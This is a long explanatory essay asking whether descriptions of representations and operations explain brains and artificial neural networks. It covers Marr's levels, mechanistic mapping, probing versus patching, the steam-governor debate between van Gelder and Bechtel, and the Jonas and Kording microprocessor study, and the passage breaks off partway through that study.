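# Can representations and operations explain brains and neural networks?

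## Explaining a system by its representations and operations

Cognitive neuroscience studies how brains produce perception, thought and action. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, studies how trained artificial neural networks produce their outputs. Both fields explain a system by describing what its internal states represent and what operations it performs on them. For example, one pattern of brain activity represents the location of a sound, and a later step converts that pattern into a head movement. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how such descriptions relate to the underlying neurons, transistors or numerical weights, and about whether a description that fits those parts amounts to understanding the system.

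Some behaviour can be explained without describing representations and operations. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the tap stretches the thigh muscle. Sensory fibres in the muscle respond by sending signals into the spinal cord, where the fibres connect to motor neurons. The motor neurons make the muscle contract, and the leg kicks. The neurologist John Krakauer, interviewed by Rutt in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, points out that one can draw this circuit on a whiteboard and see from the drawing how the reflex works. He asks what the equivalent drawing would be for understanding the word "justice", and doubts that there is one.

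Mental addition is a simple example. Someone adding 37 and 14 may first add 7 and 4 to get 11, keep the 1, carry a ten, and then add 3, 1 and the carried 1 to get 5, which makes 51. From this account, we would expect sums with a carry to take longer than sums without one, and a person who forgets the carry to answer 41. The account describes digits, a carry and steps of adding, but not brain cells.

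A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses to stand for it. The *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, and the *content* is what it represents. In mental addition, the carried ten is a content, and its vehicle is whatever neural activity keeps it available until the tens column is added. In a mechanical adding machine, the vehicle for the same content might be the position of a lever. An *operation* is a step that turns some representations into others, as adding turns 7 and 4 into 11, and an *algorithm* is an ordered series of operations. *Implementation* is the relation between an algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out.

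Neuroscientists use the word "representation" in much this sense. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say that a pattern of neural activity represents information if its function is to pass that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Philosophers disagree about how much a state must do to count as a representation, and whether even a steam engine's governor has representations.

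### Marr's three levels

The usual way of relating these terms comes from David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as the example.

At the computational level, one asks what the device does and why. To explain why the register adds prices rather than multiplying them, Marr appeals to rules that shoppers already accept. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr held that these rules define addition. They don't quite, because a register that went back to zero on reaching $100 would also obey them all. The argument needs a further premise, such as that putting another item in the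 basket always raises the bill. Nothing at this level depends on how the register writes its numbers.

The algorithmic level describes how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes to get from inputs to outputs. To add 37 and 14, a decimal register works through two columns and carries once. A binary register stores 37 as 100101 and 14 as 001110. It works through six columns from the right, carries out of the fours and eights columns, and ends with 110011, which is 51. The two machines print identical receipts for every basket but pass through different internal states. Decimal notation also makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, while binary makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of two. Marr observes that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover.

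The implementational level is the hardware. Wires and transistors can perform the decimal algorithm, working from right to left and carrying where necessary, and so can a child with a pencil. Marr also mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine that two engineers built from a children's wooden construction set.

Marr called the levels loosely coupled. Hardware affects which algorithms work well. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so algorithms that do many things at once suit brains better. But neither the hardware nor the algorithm determines the other.

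### Multiple realisation

Philosophers call an algorithm or a psychological state multiply realisable when physically different systems can have it. This gives psychologists a reason to proceed without waiting for neuroscience. If a child and a cash register can share an algorithm for addition, much of the evidence about that algorithm can come from errors, response times and which sums cause difficulty. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, make the point with chess, which people can understand without knowing what the pieces are made of. They recommend doing careful experiments on behaviour before experiments on neurons. In Rutt's interview, Krakauer gives the example of an animal that could locate a sound using either a spatial or a temporal algorithm. Researchers can identify these two candidates by analysing the task, then use brain recordings to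 decide between them.

Because of the same looseness, someone could have an excellent psychology of arithmetic and an excellent anatomy of the brain and still be unable to match them up. Evidence that a person adds by carrying does not show what in the brain does the carrying, and since many mechanisms could do it, the algorithm gives only weak guidance about which one to look for. Inferring behaviour from neural activity is also difficult because, as Krakauer and colleagues note, a single pattern of activity can take part in two different behaviours.

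### The mechanists' demand

Mechanists, a group of philosophers that includes William Bechtel, Carl Craver and David Kaplan, want to close that gap. They rely largely on two activities that Bechtel described in the life sciences. As Kästner and Crook explain in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, decomposition breaks a capacity down into sub-functions, and localisation assigns each sub-function to a part that is supposed to carry it out.

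Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a test for models. A model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, quote this requirement, which is called model-to-mechanism mapping (3M). It requires the model's variables to correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables to correspond to causal relations among the components.

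Suppose somebody models the decimal register as a binary adder. The model predicts every receipt but fails the test, because no part of the machine holds a carry out of the fours column. A decimal model passes if, for example, a pin on the units wheel pushes the tens wheel forward by one whenever the units go past nine. The pin is then the component, and the push is the causal relation that the carrying rule describes.

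Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, accept that this leaves psychology without a separate subject matter. In their view, an account of mental addition in terms of digits and carries is a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full explanation once somebody fills in the missing structure. Miłkowski, in *Limits of Computational Explanation of Cognition*, similarly argues that explanations in terms of information processing are indispensable, but that anyone who adopts them on mechanistic terms has to give up the idea that cognition is independent of its implementation.

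Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, disagrees, holding that computational explanation in neuroscience is a distinct kind of explanation and that work in the field poses difficulties for the 3M test. The cash register example gives this view some support. The bill has to be a sum because of the rules of shopping, which no one could discover by inspecting the wheels. But those rules apply equally to the decimal and the binary machine, so explaining how either one adds still requires a mapping.

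We also have to decide how detailed the mapping must be. No model of a brain would pass if it had to include every molecule. Cao and Yamins suggest that a description has enough detail when it is "runnable", meaning that running it would produce the behaviour. They also suggest matching models to brains by the principles neuroscientists already use to match one animal's brain to another's. This makes the demand easier to meet, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever picks the level of description.

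### Artificial networks

With artificial neural networks nobody can blame the gap on missing data about the parts. A network consists of units, simple numerical devices loosely modelled on nerve cells. A unit multiplies each of its inputs $x$ by a number called a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and puts the total through a simple function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

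A common choice of $f$ leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −0.5, and a constant of 0.1, the output is 0.6. If the second weight is −1 instead, the total is −0.9 and the output is 0. The output is called the unit's *activation*. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the activations of earlier layers. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Cao and Yamins point out that the formula is also a standard approximation of a neuron in the visual system, with firing rates as the inputs and the output.

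Current language models are *transformers*, a type of network introduced in 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how one works. The software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step, made of units like the one above, transforms the result. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A final layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

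Researchers can read all of these numbers, repeat any run exactly and change any activation partway through. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conclude that there is essentially nothing left to find out at Marr's implementational level, which they take to be a network's multiplications by its weights and the chips that perform them. Yet people do not understand how the networks do what they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose describing a network as carrying out computations over representations, the approach cognitive science adopted in the 1960s.

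Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide the field in the same way. Semantic interpretation is the study of which properties a network's activations represent, and algorithmic interpretation is the study of which operations the network performs on those representations. They argue that without some interpretation, one can apply Marr's levels to a trained network only trivially, by calling the vectors its representations and the whole computation from input to output its algorithm.

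Interpretability research adopted the scheme and inherited its difficulties. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that many studies find a component that affects some behaviour and present it as the mechanism, without identifying what operation it performs. The paper cites research on how language models recall facts, which found that locating the layers that carry a fact does not guarantee that altering those layers will edit the fact.

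An explanation can also match a system's outputs but misdescribe how the system produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's internal stages. The binary account of a decimal register is only behaviourally faithful, because its steps differ from the machine's. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, a paper from August 2026, similarly warns that a language model and a person may solve the same task using different representations and algorithms.

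### Decoding and use

Researchers most often investigate what an internal state represents by *decoding*, which means predicting a stimulus, a choice or a concept from recorded internal activity. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a typical experiment. Volunteers look at striped patterns in two orientations while a scanner measures activity in many small cubes of visual cortex. Using part of the data, a program called a classifier looks for a weighted combination of the measurements that separates the two orientations. The experimenters then test it on the rest of the data. If it predicts orientation better than chance, the activity carries information about orientation. Interpretability researchers do the same with a network's activations and call the classifier a probe.

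Ritchie and colleagues argue that a brain area does not necessarily represent what a classifier can recover from it, because the classifier may draw on differences that the rest of the brain never uses. They call the inference from decoding to representation the decoder's dictum. Their best example is visual motion. Most cells in the area called V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one study classifiers reached 86% accuracy on V1 and only 65% on V5/MT+. A classifier can also fail to recover information that an area does represent. In macaques, a classifier given scans of the anterior face areas could not tell one face from another, although recordings from single neurons show that those areas strongly represent identity.

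Linking decoded information to behaviour gives somewhat better evidence that the brain uses it. In a shape-discrimination task that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, classifiers could recover a shape's category from activity in two brain regions. The information depended on success in only one of them, the lateral occipital cortex, where it was present when volunteers answered correctly and missing when they erred. This correlation makes it more likely that the region contributes to the answer, but doesn't prove it.

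An *intervention*, in which the experimenter changes an internal state and observes the effect, gives stronger evidence. Experimenters can lesion or stimulate part of a brain. In a network, they can ablate an activation (remove it) or patch it (replace it with the activation from a different input). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probing with patching in transformers that count objects in images and whose tokens are pieces of the image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens flipped the answer.

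After examining a probe closely, researchers still need to intervene on the model to find out what drives its behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that separates true statements from false ones in a language model and breaks it down into many smaller features. The features closest to the probe's direction were a poor guide to what drove the model's behaviour. Intervening on features selected for both closeness and activity changed the behaviour nearly three times as often as intervening on features selected for closeness alone.

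Intervention is also inconclusive on its own. Patching shows that a token matters to the answer, but the token might carry the count or only pass on an intermediate signal that the answer depends on. A claim that an internal state represents something therefore needs evidence that the state stands for that thing and that the system uses it as standing for that thing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the philosopher Harding has proposed criteria for language models that follow this division: the activations have to bear information about a property, and the system has to use that information for its task.

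Any explanation by representations and operations therefore faces three questions. The first is whether the description is correct, meaning that the system has these states and goes through these steps. The second is whether it is the only description that fits. If nobody has looked at the carries, evidence for a decimal register is equally good evidence for a binary one. Causal abstraction, which tests whether changes to an algorithm's variables match changes to the physical system, is one attempt to solve this problem. The third is whether the description helps people understand the system. A printout of all of a network's weights is correct and identifies the network unambiguously, but nobody could learn from it how the network works.

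Krakauer and colleagues argue that knowing how to change a behaviour is not the same as understanding it. In Rutt's interview, Krakauer considers the possibility that no drawing of neurons will ever explain thought as satisfyingly as one explains the knee jerk. Scientists might learn which parts of the brain a thought requires and still have to explain the thought in psychological terms, just as mathematicians can follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing anything about the brain of Andrew Wiles, who found it.

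## Does a steam-engine governor represent speed?

Steam engines in textile mills had to turn at a steady rate while their workload changed. Attaching one more loom slowed the engine and a hotter fire sped it up, so the steam supply had to be adjusted constantly. James Watt solved the problem with the centrifugal governor, a device already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, which lets steam into the engine. If the engine runs too fast, the rising arms partly close the valve, slowing the engine. If it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

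In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can control something well without representations or operations. His paper, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, suggested that brains may be more like governors than like digital computers. If so, it would be a mistake to explain brains by what their states stand for. But if the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed, then very simple devices have representations, and finding one in a brain or an artificial network would not be a major discovery.

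### Two ways to govern an engine

For contrast, van Gelder imagined a computational governor. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, quotes its instructions, which come to this:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two match, go back to step 1. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, work out how much it has to change, and work out how far to move the valve.
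4. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

The measured speed is a representation, and comparing it with the desired speed is an operation. An engineer would probably build this governor from separate parts, such as a speedometer, a pressure gauge and something to do the arithmetic. Van Gelder thought that a device with representations will normally also compute, work through steps in order and have a specialised part for each step.

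Watt's governor needs a different description. Van Gelder gave this equation for θ, the angle between the arms and the vertical:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

The left-hand side is the angle's acceleration. On the right, ω is the engine's speed, and the constant n converts it into the spindle's speed. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, and the second is the inward effect of gravity, g, on arms of length l. The third is friction in the hinges, which opposes the arms' movement, and r sets its strength. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging up and down.

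Once the arms do settle, the acceleration and the friction are zero, so the first two terms must cancel. For arms that have risen at all, this means that

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,(n\omega)^2}$$

If the arms are 25 centimetres long, they settle at about 37 degrees when the spindle turns 67 times a minute, and at about 52 degrees when it turns 76 times. Below about 60 turns a minute, they hang straight down.

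This equation takes the engine's speed as given. But the speed also depends on the arms, because they move the valve. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, supplies an equation for that side of the loop:

$$I\frac{d\omega}{dt} = P_1 - P$$

Here P₁ is the turning force from the steam, P is the opposing force of the workload, and I is the inertia of the turning parts. P₁ depends on the valve, which depends on the angle θ, so the angle and the speed continuously affect each other.

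Weinberger also corrects the usual description of the governor as a device that keeps speed constant. If it did, the arms would never move, and the valve could never let in more steam for a heavier load. When the mill attaches another loom, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed, with the arms lower and the valve further open. Weinberger argues that the symbol for desired speed in textbook treatments is only a modelling convenience. This helps van Gelder's case, because the computational governor compares the actual speed with a stored target, while Watt's governor has no part that stores a target or makes a comparison. The four-step program therefore fails the mechanists' mapping test as a model of Watt's governor, even if both would keep an engine within the same range of speeds.

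### Does the angle stand for the speed?

Van Gelder argued that the governor performs no operations, because its movements are smooth and simultaneous. There is no point where measuring stops and adjusting starts, so any division into steps would be arbitrary. He gave four separate arguments against representations, and Bechtel answers each one.

On Bechtel's own account, a representation is a state that carries information about a thing and that a user relies on to deal with that thing. The state must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets from evolution, design or some other process of selection. This means a representation can be wrong. Bechtel's example, which follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is a radiation-leak detector that has only ever given false alarms. Its alarms still represent leaks. In the governor, the flywheel's speed cannot move the valve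 directly, so Watt added arms to convert the speed into an angle, which a linkage can respond to. The angle therefore represents the speed, and the valve mechanism is the user.

Van Gelder's first argument was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the concept isn't needed to explain it. Bechtel replies that these explanations still depend on the arm angle standing in for the engine's speed, even if they never use the word. He says people leave this unsaid because the device is so simple.

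It is hard to say what the extra description adds, though. Suppose a mechanic fits new gears that turn the spindle twice as fast for the same engine speed. In van Gelder's equation n doubles, so the arms reach any given angle at half the previous engine speed, and under the same load the engine settles at half its old speed. Bechtel can say that the angle now misrepresents the speed and the valve responds accordingly. Someone who knew only the equations and how the arms move the valve would predict the same result, but would have no reason to call it an error, because that depends on what the arms are for.

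Van Gelder's second argument was that a correlation between angle and speed would not make the angle a representation of the speed. Bechtel agrees, which is why his account includes a user of the representation. Van Gelder then denied that the two are properly correlated, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing, and the valve is already responding to the out-of-date angle. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or partly wrong. This seems right, since a bathroom scale also takes a moment to settle and still indicates weight.

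Van Gelder considered the fourth argument the deepest. Angle and speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", and he thought this relationship too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something it also helps to change. A ship's compass is a similar case, since the helmsman steers by the needle and steering changes the heading it shows.

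Bechtel also argues that a system can be analyzed into components even if they continuously influence one another. The governed engine has three components that work on different principles: steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. Biochemists likewise identified the separate reactions in fermentation, although some of those reactions make substances that others consume. But the engine's components do not perform the operations of the computational governor. Bechtel distinguishes processes that operate on representations, as when a program fetches a stored number and adds to it, from processes in which representations merely figure. The angle of the arms merely figures in a process, so even if Bechtel is right that it represents speed, the governor has no step in which it compares or combines representations.

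Tonneau, reviewing a book on representation by the philosopher William Ramsey, suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel most likely disagreed because they conceived of representation differently. Their definitions were quite close. Like Bechtel, van Gelder said that a representation stands in for something and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards it, but he added that it does so "by virtue of some general representational scheme". The rule that higher arms mean higher speeds could count as such a scheme, or one could insist on something more like a number system, in which states can combine with one another.

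### Explaining behaviour with equations alone

Van Gelder's positive proposal was to explain cognition as engineers explain the governor, with equations for how quantities change together. A well-known example concerns people who wag both index fingers. At low speeds they can keep up either of two patterns, moving the fingers in phase or in opposite phase. If they start in opposite phase and speed up, that pattern breaks down at some point and they switch to moving in phase. When they slow down again, they stay in phase. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

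$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. While it is above one quarter, φ can settle at either 0 (in phase) or 180 degrees (opposite phase), but below one quarter only 0 is stable. The equation therefore accounts for the switch, and for people's failure to switch back, without any term that stands for a finger or an instruction to move it.

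Whether the finger equation explains the behaviour depends on what counts as an explanation. Zednik (2011) describes a common view in which computational models identify mechanisms and dynamical models supply laws. Bechtel thinks this contrast matters more than the one about representations. If an explanation is a derivation from a law and some starting conditions, the equation can provide one. By Kaplan and Craver's mapping test, it only describes the behaviour, because a phase difference is not a part of the body and the constants a and b do not correspond to particular muscles or nerves. Bechtel regards the two kinds of explanation as compatible. That seems the better view, since the equation specifies the pattern of stability that any mechanism physiologists propose has to produce.

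Dynamical models can also contain representations, as van Gelder accepted, so using dynamical equations to describe a system doesn't settle whether it has them. It is most plausible that a system works without representations when what it responds to is always present, as the engine's speed is. This is much less plausible for long-range planning, which Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call "representation-hungry" because it concerns things that are absent. Similarly, someone adding numbers in their head has to remember the carried ten after adding the units. Bechtel thinks dynamicists may really be objecting to these richer representations, and credits them with making researchers ask whether each behaviour needs representations at all.

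### What more a representation might have to do

The same dispute arises over artificial networks. On Bechtel's account, the final-layer activations in the object-counting transformers carry information about the count but don't represent it, because nothing uses them to produce the answer. The middle-layer activations that did affect the answer are better candidates for representations.

Ramsey requires a representation to do more than have an effect. Richmond reports in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that Ramsey thinks it must satisfy a "job description", meaning that it must play a distinctively representational role. Relaying a cause is not such a role. The governor shows why one might want this condition. The rod between the arms and the valve also moves with the engine's speed, Watt also put it there on purpose, and the valve responds to it. If the angle of the arms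 represents speed, it is hard to see why the rod's position doesn't. Ramsey's condition excludes both unless they do more than relay a cause. A map has a better claim to be a representation, because its parts stand in for parts of the terrain while somebody works out a route. A researcher who accepts Ramsey's condition could not call the middle-layer activations a representation of the count just because changing them changed the answer, since they might only be relays.

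Nicholas Shea is a realist who thinks that some internal states really have content and that science needs to explain how they get it. Richmond quotes his starting puzzle, that physics and biology contain no obvious model for one thing being *about* another. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea ties content to the relations with the world that a system exploits to perform its functions, which are tasks it has acquired through evolution, learning or design. Training could give an artificial network such functions. If so, there is a fact about what its activations represent, and an interpretability researcher's label for them can be convenient but wrong.

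Frances Egan disagrees that content is a further property for science to discover. For Egan, a computational theory specifies a mathematical function and the causal process that computes it, and a description of what the states represent is a gloss on that theory. In the discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Egan explained that the gloss helps us understand how an animal succeeds at something, such as a frog catching a fly, and why it sometimes fails. Saying that a state in the frog's brain represents a fly connects the causal account to that success, and lets us call it a mistake when the frog snaps at something else. For the governor, the equations would be the theory and "the angle stands for the speed" would be the gloss. A network's activations represent a count in the same sense, if describing them that way helps to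 explain how the network answers questions about number. This fits the example of the new gears, where talk of misrepresentation changed no prediction but did connect the result with the arms' purpose.

Rosa Cao's approach is also pragmatic. Egan credits Cao's paper *Putting Representations to Use* with the point that representational descriptions pick out the important part of a very complicated causal process. In Middlebrooks's discussion, Cao said that memories nobody is currently recalling count as representations if they are in a standard format and the system has an established way of retrieving them. Cao distinguished these from unstructured information that the system could never use. To apply this criterion to a neural network, researchers would need to find later components that regularly retrieve the information. A probe trained by an outsider would not be enough, because it is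 not part of the network.

Michael Kirchhoff regards representations as idealisations, like the frictionless planes of physics. In *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff’s: The Idealized Mind*, he says that such terms may be useful in models but correspond to nothing in the brain. One of his examples is the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a mathematical operation that vision scientists use to describe how the visual system detects edges. He argues that neither neurons nor a physical computer can literally compute it, although it is useful to treat neurons as if they did. In his view, scientists idealise further when they conclude from a correlation between firing rates and a stimulus that the firing rates have the stimulus as their content. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), similarly treats computational models as simplifications that serve particular purposes and warns against taking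 them literally. An interpretability researcher who accepted this could keep the label "represents the count" as a tool, but could not infer that the network contains something with that meaning.

A commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that the comparison with physics fails because physicists know what friction is before they set it to zero, whereas nobody has said what neural representation is in the unidealised case. Kirchhoff agreed that the cases differ, and answered that there is no representation in the unidealised case. Bechtel and Shea would not accept that answer, because they think information together with the right kind of function makes a representation. Kirchhoff's warning about correlations does not apply to an account that already requires more than correlation.

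Richmond proposes to set aside the definition of representation and ask what representational talk allows scientists to do. He answers that it lets them project the structure of one domain onto another. Someone who found a computer on a beach might treat its electrical states as 1s and 0s and use logic to work out how its circuits interact. Similarly, researchers use the moon's irregular motion to model one of the pin-and-slot parts of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. Their model can be right or wrong about how the device works, whether or not the pin represents the moon in a philosopher's sense. On this view, a claim that an activation represents a count would be a proposal about the network's causal structure, which researchers could test by intervening on the network without first choosing between Ramsey and Shea.

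### How researchers use the word

Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, philosophers who took part in Middlebrooks's discussion, had surveyed researchers about the word. They sent roughly 12,000 to 15,000 emails and received about 800 responses from philosophers of mind, psychologists, neuroscientists and other cognitive scientists. Respondents read short descriptions of experiments. In one, a person in a scanner saw pictures of faces and cars between blank slides, and part of the brain became active. They then rated on a seven-point scale how confidently they would describe the activity as being about the stimulus, conveying information about it or representing it. Favela and Machery also tested whether the ratings depended on whether the activity was in a single neuron or a network, how reliably the stimulus caused it, and whether it had a function for the rest of the brain.

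People tended to choose the middle of the scale for "representing" and "being about". They were comfortable with causal terms, such as "processing" a stimulus or "reacting to" it. They were extremely unwilling to say that brain activity misrepresents anything, even when the activity that normally goes with faces occurs while someone is looking at a house. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear, because using it commits researchers to very little, and confused, because researchers don't separate representations from natural signs. Smoke is a natural sign of fire and cannot misrepresent it the way a bad map can misrepresent a city.

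The middling ratings can be interpreted in other ways. A careful respondent might choose 4 because a short description doesn't give enough information. Cao objected that researchers may use the word confidently in several ways that the survey did not capture. Only about one in eighteen of the people contacted responded, which Machery says is normal for this kind of work, and that was too few to compare subfields. The result about misrepresentation is more informative. Bechtel and Egan disagree about what content is, but both think that something must be able to misrepresent in order to represent. If neuroscientists reject that possibility, many of the representations they report may be no more than natural signs.

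Favela would like to drop the term "representation", as chemists dropped "phlogiston". Machery has come to doubt that philosophers can reform it, because users soon ignore or change the definitions philosophers offer. He and Favela also suggest that the term's vagueness may be useful. Molecular and behavioural biologists, for example, can talk to each other about genes partly because neither group insists on a strict definition.

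### Neural and mental representation

In the discussion, John Krakauer complained that neuroscientists use "representation" to mean both the information that neural activity carries about a stimulus and mental representation, the capacity that people use to plan or imagine and that Alzheimer's disease takes away. He thinks the shared word makes an account of the first look like progress towards explaining the second.

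His example is the stretch reflex, which makes the knee jerk. Charles Sherrington, who studied it, rarely said that the sensors in a muscle represent its position and velocity. Researchers who find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, during a task that involves thinking, are much more likely to call it a representation. Machery pointed out that one could test this claim by analysing the text of papers from different areas of neuroscience. He also doubted that neuroscientists use "represents" to mean only "correlates with", because the survey's respondents accepted causal descriptions but hesitated over representational ones. Krakauer replied that people may draw the distinction when a survey asks them to and ignore it in their everyday work.

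Under Krakauer's very narrow definition, a representation exists only while it is being consciously and overtly used, so a phone number that someone remembers but isn't thinking about does not count. Cao objected that people with Alzheimer's lose stored memories as well as the ability to use them. Machery added that a map of Paris buried in a garden is still a map of Paris. These objections are persuasive against the definition, but they don't answer the complaint about the shared word.

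Egan and Cao both accept that the two senses are easy to confuse. Egan worries most about philosophers who cite neuroscience as if it had already explained how a brain state can refer to something. Cao would let each field keep its usage as long as nobody switches from one sense to the other. Cao noted that computer scientists call any activation in a deep network a representation, whether or not later parts of the network use it, because they want to talk about how information changes from stage to stage. Someone who says in this sense that a layer contains a representation of a sentence is making a very weak claim, which does not imply that the network understands the sentence as a person does.

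## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Decoding and lesion methods are hard to check on a brain because nobody has a correct account of the brain to compare the results with. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried these methods on a machine that people already understand, a chip that ran early home video games. They found plenty of structure in the chip's activity, much of it similar to structure in brain recordings, but very little that would help explain how the chip computes.

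### Lazebnik's radio

Jonas and Kording were inspired by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year about it, but Lazebnik thought that they understood it less as the facts piled up. A schoolteacher had advised testing an approach on a problem that already has a solution, and Lazebnik did this to see whether the biologists' approach was at fault. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio that has about a hundred parts.

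They start by buying a large supply of working radios, opening them and sorting the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time and find a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long, extendable metal object, which they call the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory shows that a radio can play without this object but needs a different one, made of graphite, which becomes the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. An engineer would presumably recognise the two objects as aerials for different wavebands.

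The biologists' catalogue of parts helps them replace a part that has visibly burnt out, but not repair a radio with several adjustable parts out of tune, because neither the parts' appearance nor their connections would show the fault. Lazebnik thinks a trained repairer would succeed because engineers share a standard, quantitative language for describing circuits, whereas biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with arrows. The essay is satire, and nobody took the radio apart, so it shows only how Lazebnik expected the methods to fail. Jonas and Kording ran the experiment on a more complicated machine, a microprocessor.

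### The chip and its three behaviours

The MOS 6502 went on sale in 1975. The Apple I used it, and the Atari Video Computer System used a nearly identical version. A group called Visual6502 removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors. In each of these transistors, the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. The group used this wiring to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

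Engineers know how the chip works at every level. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, while a clock signal keeps the steps in time. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two *registers*, small stores that hold one byte each. The decoder then switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds the numbers, and a later instruction may copy the result into memory. The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders. Each adds a single column of a binary sum, such as the sum of 37 and 14 worked through earlier, and passes any carry to the next column. The adders consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording would have counted a method as successful if it had led them towards this account.

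They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls. Each behaviour was ten seconds of the chip starting up a game and drawing more than 250 frames.

### What the methods returned

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm to group the transistors around three of the registers by what they connected to and how far away those connections were. One group contained transistors that store a value in time with the clock. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another group controlled whether the registers took data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it. These are real differences in how the circuit uses its transistors, but they could name the groups only because they already knew the circuit.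 It would also have been wrong to treat the groups as different types of cell, because the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The complete wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, so it implicitly contained the instruction cycle, but grouping the transistors did not make that cycle easier to see.

The next method was the tuning curve, a graph that shows how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a "spike" each time a transistor switched on, and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but none of the five examples in the paper is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the curves reflect differences between stages of the game. If one part of the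 program runs while the screen is mostly dark and another while it is mostly bright, any transistor that switches on more often during one of them will seem to be tuned to brightness. Concluding from its tuning curve that such a transistor represents brightness would be the mistake that Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum.

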